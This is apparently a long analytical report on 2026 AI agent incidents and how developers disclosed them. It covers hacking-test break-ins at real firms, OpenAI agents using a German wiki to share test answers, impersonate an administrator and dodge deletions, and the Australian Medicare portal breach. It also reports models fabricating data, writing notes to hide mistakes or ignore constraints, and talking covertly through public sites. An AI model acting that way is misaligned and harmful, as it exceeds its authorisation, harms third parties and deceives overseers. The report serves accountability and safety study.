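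The replays also overturned Anthropic's July comparison of the models. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models behaved better, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target and the research model stopped. In the replays, the research model usually kept attacking, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 looked better than it had in July. It had assumed that the real company was a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation.

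The fourth incident fits the July explanation worst. SecurityWeek reports that the early Opus 4.6 never reasoned that it was in a simulation. In 87% of its reasoning it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and it considered that they might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1%. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the others, and had studied it in less depth by September.

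In AISI's test, Mythos 5 attacked strangers even though nobody had left the internet open by accident. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. That advice applies to Anthropic's July post. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why, in Anthropic's later copy of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%.

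The damage also looks worse in the later account. In July, Anthropic mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database in the Opus 4.7 case. A diagram in the September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Deletion is a different kind of harm because the owner has to find out what is missing and restore it. Anthropic should have included the deletion in the July account if it knew about it by then.

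Still, Anthropic publicly corrected its explanation within six weeks and stated what it had got wrong. Microsoft took six months to correct a comparable error in 2023. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check this part of its reasoning. Its agreement with METR covers eight weeks, with an option to extend, and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI had given its investigators six days and limited them to a fixed range of dates.

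### Unintended actions outside hacking tests

Anthropic also searched tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access for ordinary tasks. It found no more break-ins, then looked for milder cases. On 9 October it published a report on four types of unintended action. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, these included running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting around restrictions on access to public data. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

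Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name them, and said that some of the affected parties had asked not to be identified. The agencies then disclosed many of the details themselves. Philadelphia's police announced the false tip on the morning of the report. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) explains that the tip, which concerned a murder, came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and that the website's spam filter stopped it before detectives saw it. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip.

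The State Department supplied the details of the 20 visa applications. A spokesman said officials had not processed them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic's report had mentioned a failed practice form but had not named the agency that received the real one. When the practice form failed, the model had apparently looked for another way to finish the job, much as the models in the hacking tests had done.

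The White House called the cases unauthorised and fraudulent use of government systems. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for its riskiest tests, and then extended the cutoff to all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*.

Press accounts disagree about the dates of the visa applications. HuffPost dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 to August 2025 and the last one to May 2026. If PJ Media is right, most of the applications had been in a government system for about 14 months before Anthropic told the department, on 8 October 2026, that its model had sent them.

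## DseWiki, Gemini and Cathedral: incidents that outsiders brought to light

Anthropic found its visa applications by searching its own records. Other incidents became public in 2026 because volunteers looked for them, a newspaper asked a question, or the intruder published its own account.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in ten years before AI agents began using it in spring 2026 to pass one another the answers to a test.

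Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher and former trader, found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. A moderator had deleted many of the pages. The two worked with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to rebuild them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on 4 September.

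The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. Press figures are higher. SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The counts may differ because one edit can contain several messages. The number of agents is uncertain because the agents chose their own names and one agent could use several.

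The German news agency dpa explained the test in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. Agents had to look up information online over several rounds, with far less time after the first. Some received questions that others had already answered, so they used the wiki to tell each other which questions to expect. They also looked for weaknesses in the site and imitated one of its administrators under a nearly identical username. The real administrator deleted posts but could not keep up. On 19 June one agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and directed the others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ".

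The researchers had three clues to who was running the agents. About half the usernames referred to OpenAI ("OpenAIResearcher", for example), but anyone could have chosen them. Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The visitor records were better evidence because they showed something a prankster would have struggled to arrange. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that people or systems linked to known OpenAI addresses looked at the wiki, and the agents then stopped abruptly.

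The researchers took the visits to mean that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki by around the start of July, a week before other agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI acknowledged and disputed

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation, which did not address the claim about executives.

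OpenAI also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication. The complaint has some merit, because people who find software flaws usually warn the maker before publishing. But OpenAI had run the agents itself, so it could find out whether it had known about them without seeing the report.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It did not say in its statement when it had found out. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London had described the activity as attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. The company also said the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

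OpenAI later said it had stayed silent because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The first reason is arguable, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* took it seriously because agents' posts on a dormant wiki do not clearly fit the usual categories of breach or harm.

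The second reason is weaker. In August OpenAI had described agents turning an internal package store into a message board. The wiki shows that agents in a different kind of test had done much the same thing on a stranger's website, starting about two weeks before OpenAI staff noticed the internal board. This was evidence that the behavior was part of a wider pattern and not peculiar to the package store software. METR's agreement with OpenAI had not covered the question of a wider pattern.

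Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission did receive a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when it received it.

The report set off a search by volunteers, and within a week *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gave a longer list of sites the agents had reached. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described amateurs finding one gathering place after another. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had broken into RubyGems, a software registry for the Ruby programming language, in May. NDTV notes that, as with the wiki, OpenAI did so only after third parties had gone public.

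On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that this was not a successful hack and that the affected organisation discovered the activity itself.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

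On 16 September, OpenAI published the rules it had promised for such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework defines misalignment as any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. A case does not have to involve a break-in or cause harm.

The process starts when an employee flags something. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether to publish, and assign the case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News describes in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

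| Track | Cases | Time limit for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally those involving third parties | None |

Both deadlines have exceptions. Security, legal obligations and the need to let a supplier fix a flaw can delay the details, although OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. An employee who wants to publish and is overruled can appeal internally to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

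OpenAI's disclosure deadlines cover the cases that matter least to outsiders. The public may hear within days about an agent that misbehaves only on OpenAI's own machines, but if an agent gets into somebody else's, the case will generally go on the track with no time limit. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on that track.

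The first notice of an incident should have a deadline, even though a full investigation involving several companies is hard to schedule and a rushed account can be wrong. In July, OpenAI published a first notice two days after its alarm went off.

A second problem is that the selection criteria suit researchers much better than affected parties. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria fit a scheme meant to help other developers, but a break-in is just as bad for its victim when the method is familiar. OpenAI had justified its silence about DseWiki partly by saying that the behaviour was familiar, so the framework it wrote in response, if applied strictly, might not have led it to disclose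 that incident either. However, OpenAI does say that it will lean towards disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain.

### The six cases published with it

OpenAI released six reports the same day. Two concern the summaries that a model writes for itself when a task no longer fits in its working memory. An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of them, including orders to ignore its normal constraints. One included the line, "You do not answer to corporations or governments." During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote notes telling themselves to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing historical data.

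Another model, asked a routine question about earnings in a California county, searched public code for exposed API keys (passwords that let one program use another) and used one without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up and presented them as coming from the requested source. In a fourth report, a model already had the right answer to a question about lakes but had to cite a web page, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

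In the last two incidents, agents communicated with each other. In one, models in separate training runs used an internal software repository to post messages to each other while looking for missing files. In the other, agents working together on a task shared a workbook through public file-hosting sites, although their instructions allowed only local files.

These reports are useful, and OpenAI published them before it had fully fixed the behaviour. None describes an incident nearly as severe as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the set was not comprehensive and did not reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers.

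Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered each case. The most recent discovery was on 9 August, more than five weeks before publication, and OpenAI discovered the case of the lakes on 25 May. Fried and Sabin date uploads of that kind to October 2025 and January 2026, so OpenAI apparently took months to notice the first of them. A disclosure deadline that starts after discovery would not shorten that delay.

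### Gemini and the seven weeks of silence

Two days after OpenAI published its framework, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about the break-ins that week. They happened during one of Irregular's hacking exercises, which had the same name clash and open internet connection as the other developers' cases. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's service. In two others, it found login details in public code repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems.

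Google says the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. The company has not named the affected companies or the exact model, but it told the *Journal* that the model was not its latest, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

Several organizations knew before the public did. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google says it contacted the three companies, and Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that Google informed federal authorities. Google has not published the dates of those notices, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies heard in July or shortly before the newspaper story.

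From May until late July, Google seems not to have known what its model had done. From late July until 18 September, it knew but did not tell the public, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents from the same faulty tests at Irregular by 5 August.

Google said in its defence that nobody had been harmed, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems (Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026)). The comparison is poor, because a company that runs a bug bounty invites the hackers and tells them what they may touch. The three breached firms had done neither, and Gemini was guessing passwords at one of them because of an accident of naming. Jack Cable, who runs the security startup Corridor, objected that the models were still carrying out real cyberattacks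 outside the limits set for them.

Google also argued that this was not misalignment, since the model had stopped. Stopping may well be the best behaviour any developer reported from Irregular's tests, whereas OpenAI's model had believed it was still in the simulation. But Anthropic's research model had also stopped, and in replays it usually kept going. Google has published no comparable replays. If Gemini reliably stops, other developers would like to know how to reproduce that, which was a reason for Google to publish in July.

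### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. It said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*.

Anthropic confirmed an intrusion but called it limited. It said the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights (the files that make up a trained model), source code or conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

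The two accounts of the damage conflict less than their tone suggests. Cathedral named salary records and internal messages. Anthropic's list of what stayed safe includes neither, unless "conversations" covers messages between staff. Anthropic mentioned customer details, which matter more to people outside the company. Each side picked the facts that supported its argument. Cathedral sells security, so an alarming story is good advertising, while Anthropic has customers to reassure.

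Their evidence also differs. Cathedral can report what its agents opened, but not whether anyone else had used the same route earlier, because only Anthropic and its software supplier have the logs to check. It is sensible to treat Anthropic's list of exposed data as a minimum, as with Okta's early count of victims.

Disclosure rules that require researchers to stop once they have proved a flaw protect the people whose records are in the system, and an intruder that goes on to read salary data is hard to defend as research. But a company that writes the rules can also use them to draw attention away from its own weak security. Because Cathedral published, Anthropic had to respond publicly.

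### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

OpenAI faced no such pressure three years earlier. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. Cade Metz reported the break-in in *The New York Times* in July 2024.

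OpenAI's executives had reasoned that the hacker took no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

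Google reasoned similarly in 2026 that without harm, there was no need for an announcement. This test can be reasonable for a single minor event, but the company applies it alone and in private, based on its first understanding of what happened. If OpenAI had been wrong about who the hacker was, no outsider could have noticed.

### Why the cases give no rate

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing both how many incidents occurred and on how many occasions one could have happened. Neither number is public for DseWiki or Gemini. Anthropic supplied both for its hacking tests, and the rate was about one break-in for every 23,500 runs, but that figure covers only Anthropic's models in one kind of test with a faulty network. OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

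The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. DseWiki could be counted as a single incident or as 3,103, one for each agent that did something nobody had authorised. Irregular and its critics had already disagreed about whether break-ins with a shared cause count as one incident or several.

The incidents that outsiders found were also the easiest to detect. A wiki keeps every edit public, and these agents had put OpenAI's name in their usernames. When an agent logs in to a company's private system with a valid stolen password, only the company can read the records of what it did, and the company may see nothing odd in them. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed Anthropic's models. The volunteers' discoveries are therefore good evidence about incidents on public websites but provide very little evidence about those on private networks.

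For these reasons, the Mitiga executive's guess that the true number of incidents exceeds 80, against about 30 disclosed, is hard to trust, though a better estimate would be hard to make. The true number is surely higher than the number disclosed. The DseWiki, RubyGems, Gemini and Wikimedia cases all became public within about a month, and in each of them a developer had either failed to notice the activity or kept quiet about it.

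A better way to estimate how many incidents a developer catches is the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If volunteers found ten incidents independently and five were already in a developer's private log, the log would cover roughly half of all incidents of that type. That estimate would probably be too high, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both sides to find. The method would at least produce a number, but someone would need to see the private log. OpenAI had DseWiki on its list before the researchers did, but it has not said how many of the dozen other websites were on the list.

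## The Australian Medicare portal: a late notice to an affected government

Affected parties can't benefit from a developer's private log of an incident until the developer shares the information. OpenAI's security team had written up a break-in at an Australian government website by 12 August 2026, but OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September.

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model an ordinary research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account at length.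 According to that account, the model had trouble finding the figure, then found a way into the non-public part of the service and looked through technical information and source code for the answer.

The Medicare portal incident came out of a test of how well the model could look things up, and nobody had asked it to break into anything. The model normally needs an internet connection for that kind of test, whereas the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins during Irregular's tests came out of hacking exercises, which a developer can try to isolate from the internet.

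### From the break-in to the apology

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The dates are in Australian Eastern time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The model gets into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date |
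| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
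| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

In *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, an agency report carried by KBIA, Albanese dates the breach to 18 July. July is a mistake, as OpenAI's statement, the tabled documents and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, all put the access in June. Accounts that give 18 June use American time, since it was still the 18th in California when the model gained access.

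### The delay before discovery and the delay after it

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the delay at 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. It dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, so 54 days passed before OpenAI knew and 30 passed afterwards. This count mixes American and Australian dates. Using either country's dates throughout gives a total of 83 days, with 29 after discovery.

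No reporting rule could have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI did not yet know about the access. It found out only because it searched old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. The remedy for this part of the delay is to monitor runs as they happen and alert someone when a model does something it shouldn't on a third party's website.

A deadline for telling the affected party would have shortened the other 30 days, when OpenAI already had the facts in its files, but better monitoring would not have. If OpenAI had sent its email on the day of discovery, the government would still have waited 54 days. If OpenAI had detected the model's actions as they happened and then taken just as long to write, the wait would have been 30 days.

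A deadline that starts at discovery could also discourage companies from searching their old runs. OpenAI searched its old runs and got into trouble over what it found. A notification rule therefore works much better when companies also have some duty to monitor.

### OpenAI's reason for waiting

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's sending the notice to a mailbox that the public uses for security tips. He called the notification unacceptable and complained directly to Sam Altman.

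OpenAI had some reason to check first, because its review covered billions of runs and a review that size will produce false alarms. But Services Australia could check much faster than OpenAI because it owned the system. Its staff began validating the report on a Monday and confirmed the flaw on the Tuesday. While OpenAI was investigating, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September but did not mention the Medicare portal incident, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. He may not have known about it, since OpenAI's leaders had missed warnings from their own staff in July. If so, the company had reason to improve its internal reporting. Altman later conceded to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei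 vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

The choice of mailbox makes more sense if OpenAI thought it was reporting a software flaw. Its email described "a security vulnerability", and such reports usually go to an inbox for outside researchers. But a researcher who reports a flaw normally hasn't broken in and read the files. OpenAI's model had, so the agency needed an incident notice sent to someone who could act on it that day.

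OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), five days after Albanese's announcement and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. It promised tighter network restrictions and more monitoring, technical support for the affected agencies, help with Australia's cyber defences, and an Australian task force with independent experts to recommend how developers and governments should coordinate, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese responded that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

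OpenAI made a clearer concession on 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

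A little evidence suggests that the change was real. The week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. If the 48 hours ran from discovery, as seems likely, OpenAI had cut the second delay from a month to two days. One case can't show whether OpenAI has also shortened the first delay.

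Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have given notice of any "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip, which is consistent with "a matter of days" but gives little support for "or sooner".

### The notice inside the Australian government

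OpenAI's email arrived on a Thursday. Services Australia checked the mailbox once a day, and staff found the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it. The following Monday, the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives an early warning about "a potential vulnerability", although OpenAI had described a vulnerability that its model had already used.

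The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

OpenAI deserves much of the blame for this, since it chose the mailbox and the wording. But it also wrote in the email that its model had made a government server carry out instructions and had read internal files. A reader who understood this had enough information to call the Signals Directorate on the Friday afternoon.

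The government had also failed to notice the break-in for nearly three months. Albanese said that blocks had been stopping the agent before it found a way round them (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Either the repeated refusals raised no alarm or nobody followed one up. Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure too.

In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese announced it two weeks after the email, by which time officials had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Like OpenAI, the government waited until it understood the facts. Its wait is easier to defend because the public could do little with early news of the breach, whereas the agency, given earlier notice, could have shut the portal in August.

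OpenAI's staff had also used AI to help write the email. Kwon told the inquiry that he did not think they had, and offered to check. Days later, Guardian Australia reported that the legal and security teams had used it for some of the wording and formatting. People reviewed the final text and sent it.

### What the model read and wrote

OpenAI told Services Australia in the email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. In the apology 19 days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

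An agency will replace credentials it knows an intruder has taken, but it may delay if it has read that they were not taken. OpenAI may have found the credentials after 10 September, and officials may have heard about them at the briefing on the 22nd. Either way, OpenAI had spent a month validating the facts and still got wrong a detail that the agency particularly needed, which badly weakens the case for having waited.

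The accounts agree more closely on the other claims. In the email, OpenAI mentioned parts of internal program files and settings, a list of files, and one small test file that the model had created and read back. Australian officials said on 24 September that the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI's apology matches the officials' account, including the plural "files", and adds that the model ran commands and retrieved aggregate statistics.

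Both sides agree that the model did not reach anyone's medical records. This is stronger than a company's usual assurance that it searched and found nothing, because Marles said the portal held only aggregate figures. It contained no individual claims, benefit payments, bank details or medical histories. Marles also described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

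OpenAI's models had also been active on three other agencies' systems, and here the public details come mainly from OpenAI.

- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public anyway. They also tried to get past access controls and failed. The tabled timeline has the Medicare agent trying the institute first and turning to the portal afterwards.
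- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool and received configuration details and operational logs.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey results.

OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible. The department can determine this by checking its own access policies.

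### Criminal liability and the proposed rules

When the government announced the breach, it set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether the law was adequate. Marles said the incident "definitely" raised the first question. But government sources told the Australian broadcaster ABC early on that they thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken the law, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should try enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

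Nobody tested those laws. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported in November. As the victim, the government could have made such a report itself. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the absence of a police investigation doesn't establish that.

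The likely obstacle to a prosecution is intent, since OpenAI says nobody there meant the model to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A rapid review by government agencies proposed that officials consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then argue about the company's precautions without having to show that anyone intended a break-in.

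On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* also described this reporting as a requirement. But the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.

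The fourth recommendation covers near misses as well as incidents, and suggests protecting companies that report them. The protection would be modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company gives them about a cyberattack. Limits on how a report can be used against the company that made it are called a safe harbour. A safe harbour might have shortened OpenAI's delay if the company's lawyers were part of the reason for it.

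Ministers also plan a regulator with the power to fine AI companies, including those that do not notify the government quickly. They expect to publish draft standards by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in 2027, but have not said what the deadline for notification would be. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to notify the government.

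The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public still has no official explanation of why Australia's own systems missed the agent. When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

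## Anthropic and OpenAI: publications coordinated between competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Australian inquiry much the same answer about a reporting law. But they rarely publish together, even when an incident involves both companies' models, as the UK institute's test did in July.

### Why rivals seldom publish together

To explain an incident properly, a developer has to describe how it trained and tested the model, and a competitor is best placed to copy those methods. OpenAI removed details of its prototype's training from METR's public report. If OpenAI had been writing with Anthropic, the two would have exchanged drafts and evidence, and Anthropic might have seen those details before OpenAI removed them.

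Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts agreements between rivals. Two developers sharing information about a break-in are unlikely to harm customers, but the conversation could easily move on to when each will release its next model, and an agreement about that might be illegal. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also wanted to know when information companies volunteer to the government might become public.

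A company that signs a joint text also takes on some liability for what its rival wrote. Even when writing on its own, OpenAI wavered between "could" and "should" in describing its missed warnings, and two legal teams would have to agree on many more such word choices.

Companies also worry about being compared with their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), while trying to persuade governments that their models were acceptably safe. If one company found more incidents because it searched more thoroughly, investors could mistake that for a worse record.

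Competitors can sign a warning about other people's attacks much more easily than they can coordinate accounts of their own incidents. On 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its Hugging Face report, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

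### Testing each other's models in 2025

The two companies had worked out a format for coordinated publication a year earlier. In the early summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and on 27 August they published the results in separate posts. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI (2025) reported its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

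Each company tested only the other's public models, through the developer API. Each also relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. They exchanged results before publication to catch serious misunderstandings.

Each company published both criticism and praise of the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events. OpenAI reported that Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, and that it was easier to jailbreak (talk out of its safety training) than two of OpenAI's own models. Anthropic also judged OpenAI's o3 to be as well behaved as its own models or better, and OpenAI found Claude very good at following its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them.

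Neither company tried to produce an exact ranking, because the models were not tested on equal terms. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its test software for Claude. Access was also uneven, since Bowman and colleagues could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI printed extracts from Claude's. A year later, records of such reasoning were some of the most important evidence about why agents had attacked strangers.

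The criticism was easier to accept because, by publication day, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, so each could answer a bad result by pointing to a newer model. Relations between the companies were not especially warm. SQ Magazine notes that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service.

Separate, coordinated publications would suit an incident that involved two developers, because each would sign its own text and neither would have to accept the other's wording. Access to evidence would be a harder problem than in 2025, when nobody outside the companies had been harmed and other researchers could run similar tests on the same public models. After a break-in, the rival would need transcripts from what may be an unreleased model, which developers are especially reluctant to share.

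Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising. They thought developers could reach more people by publishing their test materials for anyone to use.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel is based on an agreement that every member signed in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and at first only they could take part.

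The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, including new jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or acting autonomously. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, according to the Forum's May 2026 issue brief. For example, a member may use a rival's warning to improve its monitoring, but not to improve its products in general. This restriction addresses much of the concern about trade secrets.

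Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has not described any of them in enough detail for an outsider to check.

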